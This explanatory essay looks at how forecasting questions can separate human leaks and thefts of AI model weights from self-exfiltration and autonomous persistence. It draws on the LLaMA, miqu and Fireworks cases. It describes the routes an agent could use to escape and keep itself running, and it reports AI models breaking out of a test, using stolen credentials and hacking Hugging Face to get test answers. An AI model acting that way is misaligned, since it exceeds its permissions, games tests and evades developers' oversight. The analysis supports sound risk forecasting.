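# Telling leaked or stolen AI models from models that persist on their own in forecasting questions

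## Leaving the developer's control by human hands or by the model's own action

"AI escape" loosely means that an AI model is running somewhere its developer cannot reach it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, so customers send text to the company's computers and receive text back without getting a copy of the model. A copy can still get out if an employee posts the files online, hackers break in and take them, or a model with access to computers copies itself to a machine elsewhere. Forecasting platforms collect probability estimates for such events, and after the deadline someone has to decide whether the event happened.

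That decision can be hard even when the basic facts are certain. Suppose a security researcher finds a closed model answering requests on servers that nobody recognises. The developer confirms that the model is its own and that it never authorised the copy. An open forecasting question is titled "Will an AI escape its developer's control before 2028?" The copy is outside the developer's control, but whether an AI has escaped depends on how the copy got onto those servers and who or what keeps it running there. The researcher does not yet know either.

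### What it takes to run a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, in which many simple calculating units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The resulting weights can be stored in a file. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

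Anyone who holds the weights can run the model with ordinary software and enough hardware, without the developer's help. RAND, an American research organisation, concentrates on the weights in its security advice because an attacker who gets them gains a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a company hosting its own model can monitor use, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The company can do none of this to a copy held by somebody else. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms or build the model into an autonomous system, and the developer may never find out.

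*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A stolen copy is in the same technical position, but the developer of an open-weight model gave up control on purpose, so there is no escape to forecast. A sensible question therefore covers only models whose weights the developer meant to keep.

A model by itself does very little. It takes in text, produces text and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it has no memory from one call to the next. To do a job that takes many steps it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model running in a harness and taking actions toward a task is an agent. (Some engineers reserve "harness" for the loop and use "scaffold" for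 the instructions and tool descriptions; here "harness" covers both.)

The parts of an agent usually run on different machines. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes the standard arrangement, in which an inference server holds the weights and runs the model, a scaffold server runs the harness, and an execution server runs the agent's commands. When a user sets a task, the harness sends a description of it to the inference server, which returns text that may contain a command, such as an instruction to run a program. The harness passes the command to the execution server, adds the result to the description, and sends the updated description to the inference server. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or gets stuck.

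People who speak of "the machine the AI is running on" tend to conflate two or three machines, and the difference matters a good deal for escape. When an agent uses Anthropic's model Claude to work on someone's laptop, it issues commands on the laptop while the weights stay in a distant data centre, so the agent is no better placed to copy them than an outside hacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*), but such a breakout does not by itself put a copy of the weights anywhere new. An agent doing AI research, however, may need weights on the machine where it works. The main obstacles to copying them are then finding a server to receive them and getting a terabyte past any upload limits the company has set.

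### Exit and operation

This section distinguishes a model's exit, the act that puts a working copy outside its developer's control, from its operation, which is whatever keeps that copy running afterwards.

A model's weights are leaked if a person with authorised access passes them on without permission. They are stolen if people without authorised access take them or have an insider take them. The model self-exfiltrates if it copies its own weights out without any person directing it to. If a hacker instructs an agent to copy the weights and send them abroad, the event is a theft, even though the commands in the logs might look exactly like those of a self-exfiltration.

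Copies also differ in what keeps them running. Most copies run because a person rents the hardware and restarts the software when it crashes. Autonomous persistence is continued operation outside the developer's control that no person directs or maintains. A model taken out by people and a model that leaves by its own action can each end up running either way, so there are four cases.

| | A person keeps the copy running | The model keeps the copy running |
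|---|---|---|
| **A person took the weights out** | A contractor posts the weights on a file-sharing network and hobbyists run them at home. | A thief installs the stolen model in a harness, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and walks away. The agent earns money and renews its own servers. |
| **The model took the weights out** | An agent copies its weights to an outside server. A criminal gang finds the file there and sells access to the model. | An agent copies its weights to servers it has rented and starts the copy, which then pays its own bills and moves when a host shuts it down. |

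In real cases like the contractor's, people with access passed on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's miqu in 2024. The agent that sets up its own copy has so far appeared in tests, where Palisade Research had agents break into other machines and start working copies of an open-weight model there. A motive exists for the thief who walks away, though that case may look far-fetched. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, mentions an entrepreneur who wants to create self-replicating agents and release them deliberately.

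Exit and operation require different abilities, which is another reason to keep them separate. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, splits autonomous replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting the model running on new computers, acquiring the money or computing power to continue, and holding on to those computers for an extended period while evading human control. When someone leaks the weights, the model doesn't need the first capability. A model far too weak to break out of a well-guarded data centre might therefore still survive on its own once someone had taken it out, and a model that managed to copy its own weights out might then fail to pay for the computers it needs.

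### Whose control

The phrase "outside the developer's control" is true of all four cases in the table, so it does not distinguish them. Official definitions of "loss of control" do somewhat better. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two. The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A stolen model on a thief's servers does not meet this definition, because the thief controls it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less clear, because it refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" without specifying which humans. The developer has lost that ability over a stolen copy, but the thief has gained it. The code lists self-replication, deception and resistance to modification among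 the possible causes, which suggests that its drafters were thinking more of the model's conduct than of theft. Still, a resolver who had only the definition could defend either including or excluding a stolen model.

The term "rogue deployment", popular among safety researchers, has the same problem. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, it means any running of a model without the developer's safety measures. The examples include both an AI that copies itself to unmonitored servers and a person who steals the model and runs it in a private data centre. METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the term in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The stolen model would count as a rogue deployment under Redwood Research's definition but not METR's,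 because the thief knows it is running.

Most fears about an escaped AI concern autonomous persistence, the right-hand column of the table. A human operator has a bank account and an address, so police can find and arrest him, and he can switch the machine off. With autonomous persistence, there is no such person to find. Human operation can still be dangerous. A hostile government with stolen weights could do more damage than a lone agent struggling to cover its server fees, but that danger would come from the government's aims. A case in which a gang finds and runs a self-exfiltrated copy is harder to classify. The exit would be alarming evidence about how the model behaves, but the running copy would be a matter for the police, much like any other stolen software.

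### When the weights stay where they are

The table covers cases in which a copy of the weights has left the developer's control, but an agent can also get loose without one. According to *Personality self-replicators*, the popular open-source agent OpenClaw stores each agent's distinctive traits in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes and calls a model on a company's servers to decide what to do next. To reproduce, such an agent only needs to create an account on a cloud service, install the free OpenClaw software, copy the text files across and start the program. Even with its notes and history included, the upload is about a millionth the size of a large model's weights and takes around a second. There is nothing wrong with this if the owner asked for the copy. The concern is an unsupervised agent that uses stolen credentials to access the model or pays for it with money it has raised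 itself.

Stolen credentials are a practical route out of the developer's control. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as the access tokens. An attacker who obtained those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions, so Anthropic moved them out of the code's reach. Human criminals already trade in this kind of access. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* describes intruders using stolen cloud credentials to target hosted models, including Claude. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* covers a campaign to resell stolen AI access that produced about 35,000 recorded attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

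No exit has taken place in the terms used here, because the developer still has the only copy of the weights and, once it notices the agent, can cut it off by cancelling the credentials. The agent may also switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight one that no company can withdraw. A question that requires weights on outside servers would resolve NO even if such an agent kept running for months. Without that requirement, the question would also count every unattended agent built on an open-weight model, although no developer has lost anything in those cases. The question should therefore state whether it requires weights on outside servers.

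### How a forecasting question gets its answer

A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions under which it settles as YES or NO. They normally name a resolution source, such as an official statistic or a government statement. The resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria, and on the forecasting site Metaculus only administrators can do so. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, leave little room for discretion, provide for edge cases and name a fallback in case the source becomes unavailable. The site generally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to settle, so a criterion that requires a forensic investigation works only if someone else carries out the investigation and publishes it.

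The guidelines also recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant, who can see everything that will happen, could give it a definite answer. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because nobody has said how to tell one type of AI goal from another. "Will an AI escape?" has the same defect, since a clairvoyant who saw the contractor upload the file still might not know whether to answer yes.

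Even a clearly worded question can resolve misleadingly. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil distinguishes ambiguous questions, whose criteria leave the answer open, from misaligned ones, whose criteria are clear but miss what the asker cared about. His example of misalignment is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch happened, but the contract settled as NO because it named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation, and the department declined to comment on intelligence matters. A question on AI escape that relies on the developer's confirmation could fail the same way, since a company whose model has got out may have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the criteria require only an unauthorised copy on outside servers, the contractor's upload settles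 the question as YES, and forecasters who were thinking about runaway agents lose points even though no model acted on its own. That would be a "spurious resolution", which *Best practices for question writing* lists among the common failures of technical forecasting questions.

When the criteria give no clear answer, a platform can either void the question, which wastes the forecasters' work, or let an arbiter resolve it according to its intent, in which case forecasters have to predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event. Better criteria depend on evidence a resolver can look up, such as an investigator's published finding that no person directed the copying, or a court document that names the customer who paid for the servers. A resolver can't look up whether a model meant to escape. The criteria also have to state how the question resolves if an investigation is inconclusive.

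A forecasting question that pools leaks, thefts and autonomous escapes removes the need to tell them apart, but it can hide changes in the separate risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a leak or theft within a year is 20 per cent and the chance of an autonomous escape is 1 per cent. If the two are independent, the pooled forecast should be about 21 per cent. If better security then lowers the chance of a leak or theft to 17 per cent while the chance of an autonomous escape rises to 5 per cent, the pooled forecast is still about 21 per cent. A reader could not tell from it that computer security had improved or that autonomous escape had become five times as likely.

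## What happened in the LLaMA and miqu leaks

At least two language models have got out of their developers' control because people passed on the weights: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and Mistral's miqu in January 2024. Everyone assumed both times that a person was responsible, but the public evidence was quite limited. It consisted of a personal download link that somebody had left among the leaked LLaMA files and a social media post about miqu by the head of Mistral.

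### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models ranging from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, who had to apply. Meta decided each application case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Successful applicants received a download link, so people outside Meta had copies with its permission before the leak, and Meta relied on them to keep the files private.

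That arrangement lasted about a week. A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights in a chatbot thread on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another, so a company has no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, a Friday, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives Friday. Analytics India Magazine gives Thursday evening, Indian time. The difference matters only if a forecasting question closes on that Thursday.

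Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to save Meta bandwidth. They did so in a "pull request", a proposed change to a project's files that anyone there can submit, and included a link to the form that researchers were supposed to fill in to apply. Analytics India Magazine interpreted this as a joke mocking the application process. Another pull request offered a torrent with an alternate set of weights.

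In a statement to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models with researchers, but did not deny the leak. It refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer outside Meta, compared the leaked model with the one Meta distributed and confirmed that they matched.

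Meta was much less guarded in its takedown requests. Within days it was asking websites to remove copies, and in one request quoted by Vice it called the upload "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice stating that LLaMA was the company's property and that nobody could distribute it without written permission. A resolver could have used that notice because it is public and dated, comes from the developer's side, and shows that Meta had not authorised the copies. But it was sent seventeen days after the leak and contains nothing about who leaked the model.

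On 6 June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used and what it had done to track the model since. They did not ask who leaked the model. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", which came close to treating the leak as a release that Meta had let happen. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, VentureBeat reported, though he told staff that Meta remained committed to open research.

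The senators' suspicion is relevant to what counts as an exit. If a developer gives its weights to many outsiders with few safeguards, it is debatable how much control it had to lose. LLaMA still counts as a leak in the sense used here, because Meta restricted access to the weights and somebody passed them on anyway. Anyone writing a question about "closed" models should specify whether it includes models that the developer shares with selected outsiders.

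### How the copies spread

The best account of the following days comes from Shawn Presser, a programmer who posts as shawwn and published the transcript of an interview he gave to The Verge on 6 March. Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than sixteen hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the download link that Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model. The link still worked, and Presser used it to download the weights from Meta's servers in about half an hour. He posted about the link online, and Meta shut it off within two hours.

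It was then about two in the morning, and Presser was at a party with friends. He went down to the basement and copied everything to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Most hosts charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which makes giving away a large model expensive, but this service did not. This took him ninety minutes. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model from his copy.

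Presser's GitHub project page, under the username shawwn, lists the download as about 235 gigabytes, which is what four models with roughly 117 billion weights in total should take up at two bytes per weight. Presser also explains there how he knew that the files from Meta's link were the same as those in the torrent. A torrent comes with a list of checksums, short codes calculated from each piece of the data, and the software will only share a file if its pieces produce the right codes. When Presser pointed his torrent software at the files he had downloaded from Meta, it began sharing them at once, so every file was identical. This supports Di Ferrante's finding by a different method.

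Presser's GitHub project contained a short script for downloading the weights. By the time Meta's notice arrived, the project and users' copies of it made up 403 repositories, and GitHub applied the takedown to all of them. Removing the script did not affect the torrent or the copies of the weights on people's own machines.

People ran those copies. Vice found 4chan users who claimed to have LLaMA working on their own computers, and the senators' letter mentions its use to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Running it took some skill at first. Meta's code had poor default settings, and many early users thought the model was bad until Presser changed the settings. A person ran the model in every recorded use, so LLaMA is a case of human exit and human operation.

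Taken literally, the definition of theft would cover every download like Presser's. He had no authorised access and fetched the weights from Meta's servers with a link meant for someone else, which he acknowledged on his project page might technically be illegal. It makes more sense to classify an incident by the first exit, since anyone could already get the same files from the torrent by the time he downloaded them. Later copies do make the first exit harder to trace, though. Someone who found LLaMA on an unknown server in April 2023 might have traced it to Presser's copy without learning anything about "llamanon".

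### Whether anyone identified the LLaMA leaker

Neither Meta nor any journalist appears to have publicly named the person who first leaked LLaMA. Meta could probably have found out. Presser supposed that the company generated a separate link for each approved applicant, and told The Verge he would be "shocked" if it did not. In that case, Meta would only have to look up the link in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine describes the identifier as built specifically to catch leakers. It may have been, but personal links are also an ordinary way to manage downloads, and Meta confirmed neither account.

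The link shows how the weights got from Meta to the torrent. Meta had sent it to one recipient, and it turned up in a script packaged with the leaked files, presumably because the leaker forgot to remove it. This is the strongest public evidence of human exit in the LLaMA case. It came from an outsider impatient with a slow download, within a day or two of the leak, and did not depend on any statement from Meta. The evidence survived by luck, since the link was stored beside the weights rather than in them and a more careful leaker could easily have deleted it.

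Even if Meta did look up the link, the name it found may not have been the leaker's. The approved researcher could have posted the files, given them to a colleague who posted them, or had them copied by an intruder. Some people speculated that a Meta employee was responsible, but Presser doubted it and thought the leaker was one of the hand-picked researchers to whom the company had sent a link. The case would be a theft if an intruder took the files and a leak otherwise. Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process does little to settle which it was, since it could refer to somebody who obtained access dishonestly or to everyone who used the torrent. The public record establishes that people took LLaMA out, but leaves it slightly uncertain whether they leaked or stole it.

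### Mistral's miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. The files did not name a developer, so people first had to work out whose model it was, whereas the leaked LLaMA model was identified from the start.

VentureBeat describes clues that miqu came from Mistral, a French AI company. The upload page gave the same prompt format that Mistral used, meaning the pattern of markers that software puts around a user's message before passing it to the model. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, suggested that the name was a contraction of "Mistral quantized", but added that nobody knew for sure. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in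 users' tests the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and in some beat Mistral Medium, the company's best closed model.

None of these clues proved that Mistral had made the model. Someone who fine-tunes one of Mistral's published models may well keep its prompt format, a name can be a joke or a false trail, and other developers' models can also score well. The clues were even weaker evidence of how the model became public. Mistral often released models with no announcement beyond a torrent link, and some users suspected that this was another such release, staged to look like a leak. Others suspected a disloyal employee or customer. If Mistral had posted the files itself, the model would not have been leaked or stolen.

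Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, explained the miqu leak in a post on X on 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. He said Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers.

Mensch's statement is practically all the public evidence that miqu was a leak. It took about three days to appear, and it covers everything a resolver would want to know about how the model got out: the model was Mistral's, the release was unauthorised, and the person responsible had access through a customer. But he did not explain how he knew. His account also suited Mistral, because it put the blame outside the company and made an impressive model look like old work. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him, and nobody seems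 to have contradicted him. A question that accepts the developer's word would have resolved quickly, but one that requires independent confirmation might never have resolved.

### Quantisation and the watermark

Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that they take up less space. For example, if a group of weights all lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can use four bits per weight to represent sixteen levels, 0.1 apart, and record only the nearest level for each weight. A weight of 0.3372 becomes level 3, which is read as 0.3 when the model runs. The file also has to store the spacing between levels, but only once for the whole group.

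A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, but about 35 at four bits. The rounded model usually keeps most of its ability and runs on much cheaper hardware. One user quoted by shawwn was running the largest LLaMA model on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, rented for $1.50 an hour. The full model needs about 130 gigabytes, but at one byte per weight it fits on the card. Quantisation therefore makes a leaked model affordable for hobbyists to run, and it would do the same for an agent short of money.

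Quantisation also makes copies harder to match, because the rounding throws away digits that nobody can restore from the file. Users soon converted miqu back to the usual two-byte format, which is more convenient for further training, but their version still contained the rounded values. An exact comparison like Di Ferrante's would fail between such a file and Mistral's original weights, even though one derives from the other. Mistral might have been able to match the upload directly if it had kept a copy of the quantised file it gave to customers.

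A watermark is a mark deliberately placed in a model or its outputs so that a copy can be recognised. In the discussion thread *Might consider attribution* on the upload page, one user asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had itself shared a quantised version with partners and that this version had leaked. If so, the leaker need not have changed the file at all, and a watermark added after quantisation would have been intact. Nobody from Mistral answered the question in the thread.

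Mensch said the model carried a watermark, but he did not say what kind it was, whether it survived, or whether it led Mistral to the employee. He identified the source quickly and mentioned the watermark in the same sentence, but these facts don't establish that it did. A watermark can only single out a customer if each customer's copy has a different one. If every copy had the same mark, it would show only that the file was Mistral's. Mistral could just as well have found the source because few customers had the model, or because the employee or the employer admitted the leak. Mensch's remark that the company had distributed the model "quite openly" is slight evidence against there being only a few suspects. The names of the employee and the customer are still not public.

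Mistral's Mensch responded on the upload page by proposing a change titled "Might consider attribution", which amounted to a joking request for credit. Unlike Meta, he did not ask for the model to be taken down. One user called it the funniest pull request of all time, and another complained that people were celebrating a stolen model. The Decoder reported that Mistral had no apparent plans to remove the files. A resolver who relied on takedown requests to identify unauthorised copies would have identified LLaMA but missed miqu.

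### Thefts reported since then

Many later headlines about stolen AI concern something other than weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, covers two events from the spring of 2026. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. This kind of attack involves collecting many of a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. The imitation can be very good, but it has its own weights, and Claude's are not copied. Anthropic also accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the program (or harness) through which Claude works on a user's software.

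In another case that year, a group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos when only selected companies were supposed to be testing it. *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they guessed the model's online location using information exposed in a breach at a contractor and one member's access as an evaluator. They could use the model, but the account does not suggest that they obtained its weights.

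A break-in at Fireworks AI in October 2026 was much closer to a theft of weights. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, some of whom also train models on its machines. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that intruders had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. The next day, intruders got into Fireworks' development computers through the provider and ran their own program.

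The company published its findings on 9 November. The intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which links this to the credentials breach. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an article by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Its heading describes the weights as leaked, but its text lists them among the data that the intruders accessed.

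Criminals reached private weights in this incident, but it is not confirmed that they took a working copy. It counts as an exit only if they removed the weights, and an intruder can open a folder without copying a large file from it. None of these accounts reports that anyone has seen the weights elsewhere. The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. A model saved partway through training will often run, just not as well as the finished one, but half a file may be useless. It is also unclear how many of the models were closed in any meaningful sense, since customers of such services often adapt open-weight models.

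The evidence that people were responsible is stronger than in the earlier cases, at least for the credentials breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and that investigators attributed the attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks also linked its breaches to the wider criminal trade in stolen AI access, which fits that motive and means the weights may have been incidental. Claims Journal notes that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the attack through the cloud provider.

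| | LLaMA (2023) | miqu (2024) | Fireworks AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact pointing to people** | A recipient's personal download link was in the torrent | Mensch blamed a customer's employee | Investigators tied the credentials breach to a criminal group |
| **Who supplied it** | Presser, an outsider | The developer | The hosting company and the investigators it hired |
| **Time taken** | A day or two after the leak | About three days after the upload | 34 days from discovery to the published findings |
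| **Still unknown** | The leaker's name, and whether the approved recipient was the leaker | The employee, the customer, and what the watermark showed | Whether anyone copied the weights out, and whether they work |

### Why nobody suspected the models

Once the LLaMA and miqu weights were out, investigators could conclude that a person had taken them, because neither model had any means of copying itself. LLaMA as Meta distributed it was a set of files and some code for generating text. Presser told The Verge to think of it as autocomplete that, given the beginning of a sentence, would supply the rest. It had no harness, so it could not open a file, visit a website or post on 4chan. A customer could in principle have put miqu in a harness by January 2024, but nobody has suggested that this happened, and models of that period were poor at carrying out long tasks on their own.

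That shortcut is no longer safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company on whose site miqu had appeared. OpenAI reported that the models had got internet access during a security test and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They used stolen credentials, previously unknown software flaws and other methods to run their own commands on the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The models were looking for test answers and did not take their own weights with them. But a human thief would also steal credentials and break into servers to get weights, and uploading a file to a public website under an invented name is much easier than that.

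If a closed model turned up on Hugging Face today under a name like "Miqu Dev", the old clues would still help to show whose model it was, but they would be less useful for showing who had uploaded it. A personal download link like the one in the LLaMA torrent would identify the recipient, but an agent on the recipient's computer could have used the same link. A watermark unique to one customer would identify that customer, but the customer's staff might have agents with access to the same storage. A company in Mistral's position would now have to explain how it knew that the employee was responsible for the upload, rather than an agent acting on its own.

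## How existing forecasting questions separate leaks from autonomous persistence

Forecasters were estimating the risk of a leak as early as May 2022, ten months before LLaMA leaked. Most of the questions they have answered since then fall into two groups. One group covers weights that someone steals or leaks, regardless of what happens to the copy afterwards. The other covers AI systems that spread or break into computer systems on their own, and several of these questions would count a model that its developer had released for anyone to download. Only one question, an informal one about AI viruses, comes close to requiring that a model both escape by its own action and then spread without help.

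The questions come from Metaculus and Manifold. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities and administrators resolve the questions. On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and the writer usually resolves it. People bet play money on the answer, so the price serves as a probability. Some of the Manifold prices quoted here reflect bets by only three or four people.

### Questions about stolen and leaked weights

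Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) opened on 5 May 2022 and covered a "leak or hack" before 2023. It concerned OPT-175B, a language model that Meta had announced that week and was sharing with researchers who applied. The median forecast among 57 forecasters was 1 per cent, and a few higher forecasts raised the mean to 3.4 per cent. The question resolved NO on 1 January 2023. Meta's next model, LLaMA, was shared in much the same way and leaked two months later, so the 1 per cent forecast would have been a poor guide to its risk of leaking.

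In 2022, everyone would have read "leak or hack" as two ways for people to get weights out, but the literal wording also covers an AI agent that hacked a server and posted the weights it found. The question requires the weights to become public, so the answer would have stayed NO if a spy agency had stolen them and kept them to itself. It doesn't require anyone to run the model.

Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier …* drops that requirement and covers weights "stolen or leaked" from any frontier AI lab before 2030. Only six people had forecast by December 2024, when Metaculus was running it with journalists from Vox. The figures of 65 and 57 per cent that sometimes appear beside the question look like one visitor's entries on the form rather than a crowd forecast.

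Counting theft and leaks together helps in a case like LLaMA's, where the public record doesn't quite settle which occurred. But the wording leaves unclear whether self-exfiltration counts. Many people would say that a model that copied itself out had "stolen its own weights", while a strict reader could answer that only a person can steal. The term "frontier AI lab" also needs a definition. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) that a list of names may miss a newcomer or an important Chinese company. Sempere instead defines a "leading lab" as one that has, in the past two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. Meta passes that test for 2023. It is harder to determine whether Mistral passes it for January 2024, partly because Meta had done much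 of the training behind miqu.

Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated …* uses the amount of training computation instead of the developer's status. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. Forecasters estimate the chance that any exfiltrated AI's estimated total will exceed a threshold before a given year, with thresholds from "10e26" before 2026 to "10e32" before 2040.

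The word "exfiltrated" doesn't identify who moved the model, which leaves open whether self-exfiltration counts here. Security specialists use it for human theft, and a Manifold question about Russian hackers requires "confirmed exfiltration" in that sense. Writers on AI safety also use it for something a model does. The essay *…but have the weights left the server* mentions experiments in which AIs tried to "exfiltrate" themselves. The natural reading covers both. On that reading, a YES would show that a large model had got out, but not whether people or the model were responsible.

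The thresholds are also ambiguous, because "10e26" means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷, in standard computer notation, but many people write it when they mean 10²⁶. A stolen model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would pass a threshold of 10²⁶ but not one of 10²⁷. Sempere mentions a smaller ambiguity, which is that some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two.

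### When the company has to announce the theft

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …* stood at 41 per cent in May 2026, with 36 traders. It resolves YES if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attacker stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must have happened after the question was posted.

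This is easy to resolve because the company's stated belief is enough and nobody has to identify the culprit. But it also makes the answer depend on what the company discloses. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* covers a hacker's 2023 break-in to an internal forum for OpenAI's employees, which the public did not learn of until 2024. If a company kept a theft of weights quiet for as long, the question would resolve as NO.

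"Cyberattack" seems to exclude an employee who walks out with the weights on a drive, but it doesn't exclude an AI attacker. If one company's agents broke into another company and took its weights, the victim could accurately disclose a cyberattack and a theft, and the question would resolve YES even though no person had directed the attack. That event fits neither theft nor self-exfiltration as used so far, because theft requires people and self-exfiltration requires a model to take its own weights. OpenAI's agents did break into another company in July 2026, which would have sounded far-fetched when the question opened around the end of 2023.

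The closest any of the four companies had come to meeting the question's criteria by May 2026 was the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos that April. An automated trader on the market, explaining its bet on NO, wrote that the outsiders had got in through Mercor, a contractor, and that Anthropic had explicitly said they did not take the weights. The incident involved a named company, a public disclosure and people using a model without permission. The question also requires stolen weights, so there is no need to decide whether guessing the model's online location counts as a cyberattack. A second automated trader referred to a different "Mythos leak", involving a blog post in an unsecured data store. That incident is much further from meeting the criteria, though a resolver skimming headlines could confuse the two.

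The 41 per cent figure is weakly supported. The trader who described the Mythos incident put the true chance at 18 per cent, and the other put it at about 25. A single bet of 78 units of play money moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent, which suggests that it met little opposition.

### Attribution to a particular thief

Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* has the most careful rules about who took the weights. Its probability is nearly worthless as a forecast because so few people have traded on it. It stood at 50 per cent with three traders in December 2025 and, according to Accrue, a site that tracks Manifold questions, at 48 per cent with four traders in June 2026. But its rules address a problem that any question about autonomous exit also faces, which is how to decide who was responsible for a break-in that the resolver can't investigate.

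The thief needs a Russian connection, which may be a link to an intelligence service, membership of a known hacking group or simply Russian nationality. Authoritative sources must also describe the thief as sophisticated. The theft has to come before 2030, and so does the attribution. For attribution, the question accepts three kinds of source:

| Source | What it must provide |
|---|---|
| A government | An attribution by an intelligence agency of a listed country or by the victim's home government, or official sanctions or an indictment citing the theft |
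| The victim or a major security company | A statement or report identifying Russian actors and stating that they took weights, which a major news outlet corroborates |
| A major news outlet alone | An investigation with several independent sources, technical details and on-the-record statements |

The source must name Russian actors, so a reference to "state-sponsored actors" would not be enough. If the victim denies the theft or the Russian role, the denial "weighs heavily" against YES. The question doesn't specify how it would resolve if the US government indicts Russian officers and the company insists nothing is missing.

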